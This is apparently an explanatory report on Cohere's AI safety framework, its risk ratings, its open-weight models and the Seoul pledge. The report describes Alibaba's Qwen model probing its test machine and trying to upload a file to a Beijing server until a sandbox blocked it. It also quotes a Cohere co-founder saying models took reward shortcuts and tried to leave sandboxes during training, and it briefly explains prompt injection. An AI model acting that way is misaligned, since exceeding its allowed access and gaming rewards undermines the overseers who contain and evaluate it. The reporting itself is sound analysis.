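# Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework: enterprise risk, catastrophic risk and the Seoul pledge

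## Cohere, the Seoul pledge and the framework of February 2025

Cohere is a Canadian artificial intelligence company that builds language models and sells them to businesses and governments. These models learn from large amounts of text to write, summarise and answer questions. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, Cohere and fifteen other companies voluntarily promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how each company identifies, assesses and limits the severe risks of its most advanced models. Cohere published its framework, *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, on 11 February 2025.

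Cohere's framework deals mainly with data breaches, insecure code, discriminatory outputs and other harms that a business can already face when it uses a language model. Most companies' frameworks set out in advance how dangerous a model may become before the company must add safeguards or stop. Cohere's has no such limits for catastrophic harms, so it is unclear whether the company has kept the promise it made in Seoul.

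### The company

Cohere was founded in Toronto in 2019. It has tried to set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic by focusing on businesses and governments more than consumers, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). Its main language models are called Command. It also sells supporting models, such as Embed and Rerank, which help a search system find and order the right documents, and a workplace platform called North. In the framework, Cohere describes customers who use its models to provide customer support, search financial information, analyse legal agreements and answer staff questions about company policy. Many of them work in finance, healthcare, telecoms, energy or public services, where regulators and internal compliance teams already help decide what software the organisation may run.

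These customers can use Cohere's models in several ways. A developer can send requests to models that Cohere hosts, through an application programming interface (API), or use the models through one of the large cloud providers. A customer with stricter needs can choose private deployment, running the models on its own servers or in its own private cloud, where Cohere has no access to the customer's data or computing systems. Cohere also gives some models away. In mid-2026 it advertised Command A+, which it called its fastest and most powerful language model yet, as "available open-source". For a language model, this means at least that anyone can download the trained weights and run them.

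How people access a model matters for safety because it determines how much Cohere can learn about their use of it. Cohere can monitor its own API for abuse and cut off accounts. It cannot monitor private deployments in the same way, or recall weights that someone has already downloaded.

Cohere is a much larger business in late 2026 than when it wrote the framework. On 29 October, Cohere (2026) announced the initial close of its Series E funding round, which has a target of up to C$7 billion. Dina (2026) reported on the technology news site The Next Web that the full round would value the company at C$35.7 billion, and that Bloomberg put its value before the new money at US$20.5 billion, roughly triple that of a year earlier. The companies of Schwarz Group, a European retailer, lead the round, and the chipmaker Nvidia is also investing. Cohere would not say how much investors had already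 committed towards the target, though its chief financial officer told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". By Cohere's own figures, annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September, and the number of customers rose twentyfold to 300. Its customers include the banks RBC and TD, Bell Canada and Fujitsu.

The Canadian government, one of the new investors, will buy up to C$1.6 billion of shares in stages, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). "Sovereign" here means that a country or organisation can run the technology under its own control. In return, Cohere promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there, and keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters. The only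 item on the government's list that concerns safety is that Cohere will "keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute", and no item mentions the framework. The government also expects the money to let Cohere develop "far more advanced models", which is relevant to the framework because Cohere wrote it for the models of early 2025.

On 16 September 2026 Cohere announced a definitive agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, following a plan the two had made public in April. The combined company would keep the name Cohere, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. The deal still needed final regulatory approvals when the companies signed, and no report of its completion had appeared by early December. In May 2026 Cohere had also announced that it had obtained FedRAMP High authorisation, a US security clearance for cloud services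 that opens the way to sales to federal agencies.

### How a safety framework usually works

The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company policy followed in September of that year. A typical framework is a set of conditional promises. A company begins with threat models, which are plausible routes from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve published policies, the most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. For each route, the company defines a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the model would pose a severe risk without additional safeguards. It then tests its models against the threshold, ideally in ways that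 draw out everything they can do, because a weak test can understate a model's abilities. When a model reaches the threshold, the company must apply the safeguards it promised, which are tighter security around the weights to prevent theft and restrictions on what users can get the model to do. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company holds back the release, and under some policies it also stops development.

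OpenAI's policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) create a *known* biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI undertook not to deploy such a model until safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk, and to put suitable security controls in place during development. A second threshold, "Critical", covers, among other things, a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous *new* threat. For models at this threshold, OpenAI promised safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release them.

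This design is appealing because the company commits itself before the dangerous model exists, when it has little to lose by holding back. Outsiders can later ask whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the safeguard followed. The design also depends on someone being able to say where the threshold should be and to test for it. Cohere disagreed with most of the field on this point.

When METR first compared such policies, in August 2024, every one it studied used capability thresholds. By December 2025, nine of the twelve did; the exceptions were Cohere, the Korean internet company Naver and the chipmaker Nvidia. METR also checked each policy for eight other common elements and found four in Cohere's framework: security for model weights, safeguards at deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the framework. It did not credit Cohere with conditions for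 halting deployment or development. Counting capability thresholds, Cohere had four of the nine elements, the fewest of the twelve companies. METR recorded only whether each element was present, not its quality, so the low score mainly shows how far Cohere departed from the usual form.

### The Seoul pledge

The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, here called the Seoul pledge, on 21 May 2024. An unofficial copy of the text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's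 *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records more signatories added on 7 February 2025, and METR counted four newcomers by the end of that year.

The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to assign responsibility for these commitments within their companies and to be open about how they carried them out. The pledge is voluntary and covers Cohere's models only if they count as frontier AI, broadly the most capable general-purpose models.

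Each company was to show how it had met these commitments "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks". The pledge set the deadline only as "the upcoming AI Summit in France", which took place in Paris in February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, gives the date as 10 February, the summit's opening day. Cohere published on the 11th, while the summit was still going on. On a strict reading that was a day late, but other signatories did much worse. By December 2025, METR had found policies from only ten of the original sixteen. It had found none from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai.

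Under the pledge, each company's home government may also contribute to the thresholds and receive details too sensitive to publish. Cohere's home government is Canada's, which has been committed since October 2026 to becoming a shareholder in the company. The government with the best standing to press Cohere about thresholds would therefore also have a stake in its growth.

### The document

The framework, version 1.0, is 19 pages long. Its five components roughly follow the order in which Cohere would deal with a risk.

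| Component | Main contents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Risks from what models can do, risks to Cohere's systems, possible harms in the customer's setting | 5–8 |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Layered security, limits on harmful outputs, safeguards at each stage of a model's life | 8–14 |
| Risk assurance mechanisms | Evaluations, attempts to break into or misuse the models, tests by customers, the decision to release | 14–17 |
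| Transparency | Published documentation, feedback and improvement | 17–18 |
| Research and external stakeholder engagement | Support for independent researchers, work on industry standards | 18–19 |

Mitigation takes up the most space in the framework, and much of it would be familiar to buyers of business software, such as access controls, code reviews, monitoring and penetration tests. A short passage on catastrophic risks opens the third component. In it, Cohere describes other companies' capability thresholds and explains why it takes a different approach. Its main reason is that research on such risks is still immature.

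The five components are based on three principles. In the post launching the framework, *Introducing Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) calls the first "Evidenced Risks", meaning that it concentrates on real-world risks that are "known, measured, or observable". Under the second, "Assessed in Context", Cohere judges a risk by how it and its customers use the model. A model used inside a bank, with the bank's controls on staff and data, can therefore carry a different level of risk from the same model in a public chatbot. The third, "Holistically Managed", means that Cohere builds safety and security work into the development of models and systems from the start.

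The first principle shapes the document most, and its wording varies slightly between the framework and the launch post. The framework refers to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", while the launch post says "measured". A risk can be measurable before anyone has measured it, so under the framework's wording a catastrophic risk would come within scope once somebody had a sound way to test for it. The launch post's wording might require that somebody had already measured it. Both versions exclude dangers that are merely plausible, which safety frameworks usually exist to prepare for.

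The launch post is blunter on this than the framework. "We are not focused on speculative risks", Cohere wrote there, and contrasted these with the practical problems that businesses and governments face today. The post does not list the speculative risks, but the framework describes other companies' thresholds as addressing risks "speculated to arise" when models gain certain abilities, such as doing autonomous research or helping with biological threats. So the launch post's "speculative" risks are, at least in large part, those that most other signatories had made central to their frameworks. Cohere acknowledges in the framework, though, that long-term risks are important to consider.

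Yet in the same launch post, Cohere presented the framework as an answer to the Seoul pledge, describing it as part of several industry commitments, "including those from the 2024 Seoul Summit". The framework's 19 pages do not mention Seoul. They also serve as an account of how a software supplier manages risk, and a customer who read nothing else would take the framework to be only that.

On the last page, Cohere thanks researchers at two non-profit organisations for reviewing the framework and giving feedback: the Centre for Democracy and Technology, which works on digital rights, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies data and AI. Cohere did not publish their comments or say what it changed in response, so the acknowledgement is evidence only that it consulted them.

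### One version so far

Cohere called version 1.0 "the first published version" and said it would update the document as it developed new practices. No second version had appeared by early December 2026, almost 22 months later, and on 2 December the launch post still described the framework as the first published version. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company policies from a year earlier, has a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but only a publication entry for Cohere.

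Anthropic is a useful but extreme comparison. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and seven of them came out after Cohere's framework. Frequent revision is not necessarily good, since a company can use it to loosen its promises as easily as to tighten them. The Seoul pledge also sets no timetable for new versions. It requires a public explanation when a company's approach changes, so Cohere's silence is consistent with an approach that has stayed the same.

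Some of the text is nevertheless out of date. It refers to the company's research lab as Cohere For AI, since renamed Cohere Labs, and it predates the Aleph Alpha agreement and the Series E. Cohere may well have changed its internal practice since February 2025, but its public account still dates from then.

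## How Cohere decides which risks matter

Cohere assesses risks in three steps. It looks first for risks that come from the strengths and weaknesses of language models, then for threats to the computer systems around them. Finally, and most importantly, it estimates how likely and how severe the harms would be in a business that uses the models. Cohere rates the most severe harms on its list as unlikely because it expects employers to keep their staff from misusing the models. It has since put its flagship language model online for anyone to download, including people who have no employer supervising their use.

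### Risks from what the models do

Cohere uses the word "capability" differently from most companies' safety frameworks, where it means something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Cohere notes that language models are good at producing text and code but have limitations, because they generate content from statistical patterns in their training data. If the data leave out some groups of people, contain outdated portrayals or hold too much hateful material, the model can reproduce those faults. Cohere therefore focuses on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring", given the tasks that models do well and the limitations in how they work. "This is what we refer to as 'model capabilities'", it adds.

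"This" could mean the likely risks or the mix of strengths and limitations behind them. Either way, Cohere counts a model's weaknesses as well as its skills, so a tendency to misjudge women's résumés belongs on the list as much as an ability to write code. Cohere also considers how likely a harm is before considering how bad it would be. A company following the usual approach may spend months testing for an ability that hardly anyone would misuse, because a single misuse could kill thousands of people, but that ability may never reach the list under Cohere's wording.

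Cohere sorts the risks it finds by the user's intention. Some come from malicious use, such as generating content for cybercrime or child sexual exploitation. Others come from harmful outputs in ordinary use, such as an inaccurate answer that hurts a person or a group. The distinction matters in practice because a company can refuse a malicious user's requests or close the account, but it has to improve the model to protect an honest user from bad answers.

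The distinction works less well for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running software, searching files or sending messages. An agent might delete a customer's records without being asked. Cohere could classify this as ordinary use by treating an action as a kind of output, but its examples in this part of the framework all concern generated content.

### Threats to the systems around the models

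Cohere names three main sources for identifying the risk of attacks on its models and the computers that run them. The first is the set of vulnerabilities that OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) has identified. OWASP is a non-profit that ranks the most serious weaknesses in software and keeps a separate top ten for applications built on language models. The second is MITRE ATLAS, a public database of techniques for attacking AI systems. The third is threat modelling by Cohere's own staff, who work out who might attack a system and how. They review how customers use the models and prepare countermeasures before deployment.

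These methods identify problems such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and theft of the model. In an inference attack, someone uses a model's answers to work out what private information was in its training data. In an injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document or message, and the model follows them when it reads the text. Cohere also monitors its own security controls continuously, because a weakness in an ordinary server can expose a model too.

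This part of the procedure is conventional and sound. OWASP and ATLAS pool the experience of many organisations, and a customer's security team can check Cohere's work against the same lists. But the lists mainly cover attacks on AI systems. They cannot show how somebody might use a model to cause a catastrophe, which is the question other companies' frameworks start with. Whether Cohere examines that question depends mostly on its definition of capabilities, which emphasises high likelihood.

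### Four rated examples

After listing risks, Cohere considers what harm they could do in the businesses where customers use its models. Individual users may be harmed, for instance by exposure to violent content. Society may also be harmed, as when a model consistently fails for one demographic group or malware violates many people's privacy. Cohere illustrates the method with four examples, shortened here.

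| Harm and setting | Intention | Likelihood, with Cohere's reason | Severity, with Cohere's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome: a model summarises résumés for managers who are hiring | Unintentional | High: there is a large body of research on this harm | High: a person could lose a job opportunity, and at scale whole groups could suffer |
| Insecure code: a model writes code for developers who manage a company's proprietary data | Unintentional | Medium to High: the model could introduce a vulnerability into the company's code | Medium to High: depends on the vulnerability and the data; severe flaws invite cyberattacks that affect individuals and society |
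| Child sexual abuse material: a user asks a writing assistant for stories involving it | Malicious | Low: enterprises typically control the acceptable use of their internal assets | Very High: children can suffer extremely severe bodily and psychological harm |
| Malware: a user asks a model for code that could help spread malware | Malicious | Low: the same reason | High to Very High: depends on the code and its misuse; possible results include widespread financial loss and identity theft |

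Both "Low" ratings rest on the assumption that employers' controls deter misuse. This is reasonable for a bank or an insurer, where employees usually sign in under their own names, on machines the employer manages, and can lose their jobs over what they type. Most people in that position will not ask the company's writing assistant for malware. The controls do less against a thief who has stolen an employee's password, or a customer organisation that is itself malicious.

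Cohere's reason for the first rating is odd, because the amount of research on discrimination reflects how much attention researchers have paid to it, not how often it happens when managers use a model to hire people. The reasoning works better if "likelihood" partly means strength of evidence, which would fit Cohere's principle of concentrating on risks that are known, measurable or observable. But then a new danger would score low because few people had studied it.

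Cohere also does not define its scale. "Low" could refer to the chance per request, per customer or per year. It gives no rule for combining likelihood and severity, so a reader cannot tell whether malware (unlikely but very severe) ranks above or below insecure code (fairly likely and fairly severe). Cohere calls the assessment illustrative, and may have a fuller method that it has not published. It still acts on harms that it rates low, testing its models for child sexual abuse material and monitoring for malicious use where it can see what users do.

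### The malware example in three settings

Below its four examples, Cohere adds that using the same models in a consumer chatbot, for example, "would result in a different risk profile". It does not describe that profile, but readers can try to work it out for the malware row.

If a model used inside a company can write working malware when asked in the right way, Cohere rates the likelihood of this harm as low. If the same model runs behind a public chatbot, anyone can open an account, perhaps with a throwaway email address, and no employer will punish them. The operator can still refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts.

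If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines, where nobody else sees their requests, and can retry requests as many times as they like. With some skill, they can also retrain the model to refuse less often, and nobody can take the retrained copy away from them.

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration, and only the differences between the rows matter. The last two likelihood ratings are also illustrative, since they apply Cohere's scale to settings that Cohere did not rate.

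| Setting | Users | Share who try to get malware | Share of those who succeed | Successes per year | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business tool | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1 | Low (Cohere's rating) |
| Consumer chatbot | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 100 | Medium |
| Open weights | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50 | Medium to High |

For every million users, this gives 1 success in the business tool, 100 in the chatbot and 500 with open weights. The severity rating stays the same because Cohere bases it on the code and how somebody misuses it. A victim of identity theft loses as much wherever the code came from. Cohere is therefore right that context matters, possibly a great deal, but this also means its published "Low" is of little use for judging the risk of the same model released to the public.

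Cohere already offers something close to the chatbot. *Introducing Command A+* (2026), the launch post for Cohere's flagship language model, includes a link to try the model for free on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Visitors do not need to work for a company or be covered by an employer's acceptable-use policy to try it.

### Rare harms and large numbers

Sorting risks by likelihood works well for everyday hazards, which a company sees often enough to learn from, but badly when one rare event could do more damage than all the common ones together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a data leak has a 50% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $1 million, while a cyberattack on a power grid has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would cost $100 billion. The average yearly loss, which is the probability multiplied by the cost, is $500,000 for the leak and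 $10 million for the attack. The attack's average loss is twenty times larger, but a company that first set aside all unlikely risks would never calculate it.

Cohere's severity ratings would do little to raise the attack's priority. The highest rating it uses is "Very High", which it gives to child sexual abuse material. An event that killed ten thousand people could score no higher, so the scale cannot distinguish a terrible crime against one person from a catastrophe. That may not matter to a bank choosing a writing assistant, but it does matter in a document that Cohere has also offered as its answer to the Seoul pledge on severe risks.

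A harm can also be rare for each customer but fairly common for the supplier. If each of Cohere's 300 customers had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of some incident each year, the annual probability of at least one incident would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. A rating "in context" describes the risk to one customer. Cohere would also need to know the total risk across customers, and it does not explain in the framework how it would calculate that from the individual ratings.

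In October 2026 Cohere made this kind of calculation for a competitor's model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes the case. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model first wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then looked through a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and tried to upload a test string to a storage server in Beijing, as Constantin reported in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (2026). Cohere's sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, blocked the attempt.

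Such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. Cohere pointed out that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could still see up to 100 such calls, and considered that worth a public warning. The same calculation applies to the harms that Cohere rates as unlikely in its own models.

It is unclear how alarming the Qwen case was. Other researchers soon attributed it to a messy training environment, as Сизов reported in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. If Alibaba's practice tasks routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have picked up the habit there. Critics also objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour. To look for a trigger, Cohere had given the model the opening of the network command from the incident and let it finish the line several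 hundred times. Between 23% and 36% of these continuations went to an address that gives cloud servers their temporary access keys. Because Cohere supplied the start of the command, those percentages don't show how often this happens in normal use. Cohere said it could not tell whether the upload attempt was deliberate or a leftover from training.

### Models that anyone can download

Cohere had published model weights before it wrote the framework. In March 2024, for example, it released those of Command R for non-commercial use. Command A+, released on 20 May 2026, was the company's first model under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to VentureBeat. That licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose, including commercial ones.

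Customers who get the model from Cohere sign a commercial agreement that includes its Usage Policy. Cohere mentions only the Apache licence for the open-source route. In its press statement, Cohere (2026) presented the absence of licensing restrictions and customers' full control over deployment as selling points. Someone who downloads Command A+ at home is therefore not bound by an employer's rules or, as far as the licence goes, by Cohere's.

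Command A+ is too large for most people to run on their own computers. It has 218 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and uses about 25 billion of them at a time. Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, the download page for the most compressed version, lists a minimum of one Nvidia B200 or two H100s. Few people own these data-centre chips, but anyone with a credit card can rent them by the hour. The page showed 86,408 downloads in the previous month. One person or an automated system can download a model many times, so there were probably fewer users than downloads, but this is still far more activity than one would expect from 300 business customers.

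Three weeks later Cohere released a much smaller model for programmers. Cohere's *North Mini Code* announcement calls it the company's first open-source agentic coding model, meaning it can work through a programming task by itself. It has 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time, and Cohere describes it as suitable for local deployment. It also has an Apache licence. Unsloth has since made it easier to run by releasing a repackaged version, *North-Mini-Code-1.0-GGUF*, with instructions for fitting the model to the memory of the user's graphics card. A hobbyist with a good home computer could plausibly use it.

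North Mini Code is directly relevant to two of Cohere's four examples, insecure code and malware. In the framework, Cohere imagines developers writing code on their company's servers, and an employee whom company rules restrain from writing malware. But when a coding model runs at home, Cohere can't count on there being a company or company rules.

The launch post for Command A+ has the subtitle "Making sovereign agentic capabilities available to all". This is a generous aim with good reasons behind it, since open weights let a hospital or a small government keep its data on its own systems and stop depending on a foreign supplier. But Cohere based its ratings on employees, a narrower group than "all".

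### Agents and government customers

Even inside a business, the assumption about employers covers only some of the risk. North, Cohere's workplace platform, lets a business build agents that use its own files and software. Cohere says that Command A+ grew out of a year of deploying North, and the model is much better at agents' work than its predecessor. Scores rose from 37% to 85% on 𝜏²-Bench Telecom, a customer-service benchmark, and from 3% to 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks.

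An AI agent can cause harm even when the employee using it behaves well. It may misunderstand the task or follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email. An employer's acceptable-use policy does not prevent either problem. Giving an agent access to systems such as customer records makes it more useful to the company but also increases the damage a mistake can do.

Cohere knew of this problem when it wrote the framework. Its table of safeguards lists "excessive agency" as a risk during deployment and further training. The term comes from OWASP and refers to a system with more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. But none of the four examples involves an agent, so Cohere has not shown how it would rate one.

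Cohere's staff have since seen its models misbehave in training. When TechCrunch asked about the Qwen incident, co-founder Ivan Zhang said the models had picked up strange habits and found shortcuts that earned credit without doing the task properly, Сизов reported. Zhang added that models sometimes get very creative in trying to leave their sandboxes. He gave no figures and was describing training, where containment is tight, but this is still a first-hand report of a harm that can occur without a malicious user.

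Cohere also sells to defence and intelligence bodies. In June 2025, four months after publishing the framework, Cohere (2025) announced a partnership with Second Front, whose platform helps software suppliers get their products approved for use on US and allied government systems. The deal covers Cohere's models and North. Cohere suggested that AI could analyse large volumes of internal data in real time to support operational planning and strategy. It referred readers to the framework for its approach to security.

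A defence ministry probably controls its staff more tightly than a bank does, so rogue employees may be an even smaller worry there. But honest mistakes could be more serious, since a wrong summary of intelligence could affect a military operation, while a wrong summary of a company's holiday policy only causes annoyance. Government customers may also want to use a model against somebody and have full authority to do so. Cohere's framework mentions the public sector and public services, but it gives no example from defence and does not discuss harm that a customer intends and permits. Its examples of malicious use involve users whom the customer would want to stop.

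### AISLE and the skill of finding flaws

On 13 November 2026, Cohere announced that it had completed its purchase of AISLE, a cybersecurity company with a base in Prague. Nichols confirmed the completion in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). AISLE builds AI systems that search software for unknown vulnerabilities and help repair them. When it announced the deal in October, Cohere credited AISLE with finding more than 500 such flaws across over 100 software projects in its first year of public operation. They included all 12 flaws fixed in the January security release of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Each project's maintainers review the findings independently.

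This work makes software safer, and Cohere bought AISLE for defence. It also hired the team behind cubic, a tool that uses AI to review code, which could help with the insecure code in its second example. But SecurityWeek's *AISLE Emerges From Stealth With AI-Based Reasoning System to Remediate Vulnerabilities* describes AISLE's method as detecting, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities, and attackers use the first two steps to break into computers.

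Cohere plans to bring this skill into its main models rather than keep it in a separate product. AISLE co-founder Stanislav Fort is joining the group that researches and trains those models, and Cohere hopes that hard security problems with checkable answers will help it evaluate and improve future versions. If that works, later Command models may be considerably better at finding exploitable flaws than the models Cohere had in mind in February 2025.

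The purchase also weakens a possible reason for leaving out advanced cyberattacks. Cohere concentrates on risks that are known, measurable or observable today, and 500 confirmed vulnerabilities are all three. They do not prove that a model could carry out a catastrophic attack, which takes more than a list of flaws. But they do show that models can find flaws, and by Cohere's own test that ability now belongs among the risks to assess.

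### What Cohere can say in reply

Cohere has a good answer to much of this. It labelled its ratings as illustrative, tied them to enterprise use and stated that another setting would produce another risk profile. On this view, Command A+ needs a new assessment by the same method, but it does not refute the existing ratings. The enterprise setting is also the normal one for Cohere's business. The company says that in most cases its customers run the models in their own environments. A supplier that ignored this might restrict a hospital's tool because of what strangers could do with it, and make the hospital worse off without protecting anyone.

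Cohere could add that its open models give criminals little that they could not get elsewhere. This is the right comparison for open weights, since what matters is the harm that would not otherwise have happened. Command A+ also failed three-quarters of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, which suggests limited hacking ability. But Cohere advertised it at launch as beating other leading open models on a general index of ability. A model that is better than the alternatives may also be more useful to criminals, so Cohere would have to test whether it is.

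If each setting has its own risk profile, as the reply assumes, Cohere also has a duty to assess the risks of public download before it publishes the weights, because it cannot withdraw them later. Neither the launch post for Command A+ nor the model card from Cohere Labs includes likelihood or severity ratings for public use. Cohere may have done such an assessment privately, but the framework does not require one, since it has no separate procedure for models that anyone can download.

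## How Cohere protects models and data and limits harmful outputs

Cohere's strongest protection for customers' data is to let them run its models on computers that Cohere cannot access. This also prevents Cohere from noticing when somebody misuses a model, so in the framework it makes customers responsible for detecting misuse. Its other security measures are mostly standard practice for a careful software company, and outside auditors have checked some of them. There is much less public evidence about how well Cohere prevents harmful outputs.

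### From training data to fine-tuning

Cohere's framework sets out risks and safeguards for four stages of a model's life. At the first stage, collecting and preparing data, an attacker might plant harmful examples, or the data might represent some groups of people badly. Cohere's main defence against planted data is to track lineage, which means recording where the data came from, how staff processed and stored them, and who may open them. Cohere cannot tell from this record alone whether data are harmful, but if it learns that someone has tampered with a website, it can trace and remove whatever it collected there.

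To deal with unbalanced data, Cohere can include more examples from an underrepresented group or give the existing ones more weight in training. It has to measure the imbalance first, and it lists inaccurate proxies as a separate risk. For example, a developer who guesses people's ethnicity from their surnames may adjust for an imbalance that doesn't exist.

Cohere also limits who can reach the data, partly through just-in-time access. Engineers request access to a sensitive system for a specific task and lose it soon afterwards, so a stolen password will usually open very little.

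At the second stage, training and testing, the risks include theft of the model, data leaks and inputs that attackers design to make the model fail. Cohere also looks for uneven performance across groups of users. Suppose a model handles 95% of requests correctly for nine-tenths of its users but only 60% for the rest. Its overall score is 91.5%, which looks healthy even though the smaller group gets poor service. Cohere's safeguards include red teaming by people from several disciplines, advice from subject experts and research into local languages and cultures, all of which could help uncover such a gap. Cohere then adjusts the training data and algorithms.

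Deployment, the third stage, has the longest list of safeguards. One of its main risks is prompt injection. A job applicant, for example, could hide a line in a résumé telling the model to rank them first. Cohere uses filters that look for planted instructions, along with blocklists, classifiers that sort safe text from unsafe, and human reviewers. Filters for planted instructions are hard to make reliable because a language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text, and an attacker can keep rewording the hidden line. Cohere gives no figures for how many attacks its filters catch.

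For private deployments, Cohere packages its models in containers. A container bundles a program with the other software it needs, so that it runs the same way on any suitable machine. A flaw in any of that software may let an attacker in, even if the model itself behaves well. Cohere updates its containers with security fixes and supplies new ones when customers report vulnerabilities. Cohere has no access to private customers' computers, so customers presumably have to install the updates themselves, but Cohere does not say in the framework who checks that they do.

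Cohere also isolates customers' environments, so that an intruder in one cannot move into another, and blocks unintended network connections between them. Its sandbox used a similar barrier to stop the upload that Alibaba's Qwen model attempted. Cohere also lists "kernel-based LLMs", a nonstandard term that it does not explain, though the stated purpose is to stop sensitive data leaking through shared memory.

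The last stage is improvement and fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might do this to teach a model its terminology. Most of the deployment risks remain, and design choices can widen differences in how well the model serves different groups. Cohere's safeguards are continuous evaluation, more red teaming, and incentives for outsiders to study the models and report flaws. Cohere acknowledges that customers may do the fine-tuning themselves, but does not make anyone responsible for retesting the model afterwards. This omission is significant because further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the customer only wanted to teach it medical vocabulary.

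### The security programme

Cohere protects these stages with what it calls defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. The layers include multifactor authentication, monitoring of staff devices, code reviews and penetration tests. Cohere says in the framework that it aligns this programme with SOC 2 Type II. SOC 2 is an auditing standard for companies that handle other organisations' data, and a Type II audit examines whether the controls worked over a period of months.

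Cohere states on its Trust Center, a web page for customers' security teams, that it undergoes a Type II audit every year, which goes beyond aligning itself with a standard. It also hires an outside firm to run penetration tests at least annually, and tracks serious findings until it has resolved them. Current and prospective customers can request the audit report if they sign a confidentiality agreement, but the public cannot see it.

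Cohere restricts internal access to the weights of unreleased models "even more strenuously" than access to other sensitive systems, but it does not describe the extra measures. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without Cohere's filters or account checks. For a model such as Command A+, whose weights Cohere later published, these restrictions were useful only until the release.

Cohere also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. A responsible disclosure policy sets the rules and protects researchers who follow them. Together, these give people who find a flaw a reason to tell Cohere first.

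### Keeping data away from Cohere

Private deployment does more for confidentiality than most of these controls, because Cohere never receives the customer's data. If a bank runs a model inside its own network, its staff can ask about a client's accounts without sending the question to Cohere, so a break-in at Cohere would not expose it. According to Cohere's *Industry-leading AI security and data protection* page, the company also has no access to the data or computing infrastructure of customers who use its models through large cloud providers.

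Customers who use Cohere's own hosted platform have to trust the company with more of their data. Cohere says in its enterprise data commitments, last updated in December 2025, that it logs their prompts and the models' answers and normally deletes them after 30 days. It may keep them longer if it suspects misuse, or if a law or contract requires it. Customers can opt out of having Cohere train on their data. Some can also get zero data retention, under which Cohere keeps no log of prompts or answers.

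In January 2026, Cohere introduced Model Vault for customers who want isolation but find running their own hardware too expensive (Cohere, 2026). Cohere manages dedicated machines for each customer, and by late 2026 it offered zero data retention there by default, according to its release notes. It has since added an encrypted version whose contents even its own staff cannot read.

Cohere's *Security Model* page describes how the encrypted version works. Software on the customer's side connects only if the remote machine proves that it is genuine and is running the expected code. The software then encrypts the prompt with a key that the protected part of the machine generated and never shared with Cohere. The machine decrypts the prompt only inside that protected part, where the hardware shields the memory from the rest of the system, and sends back an encrypted answer.

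Cohere acknowledges that an observer could still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they call, and that a sophisticated attacker might infer secrets from the hardware's timing or power use. Even so, for a customer worried about a dishonest Cohere employee, the protection is much stronger than a promise in a contract.

### Three goals for outputs

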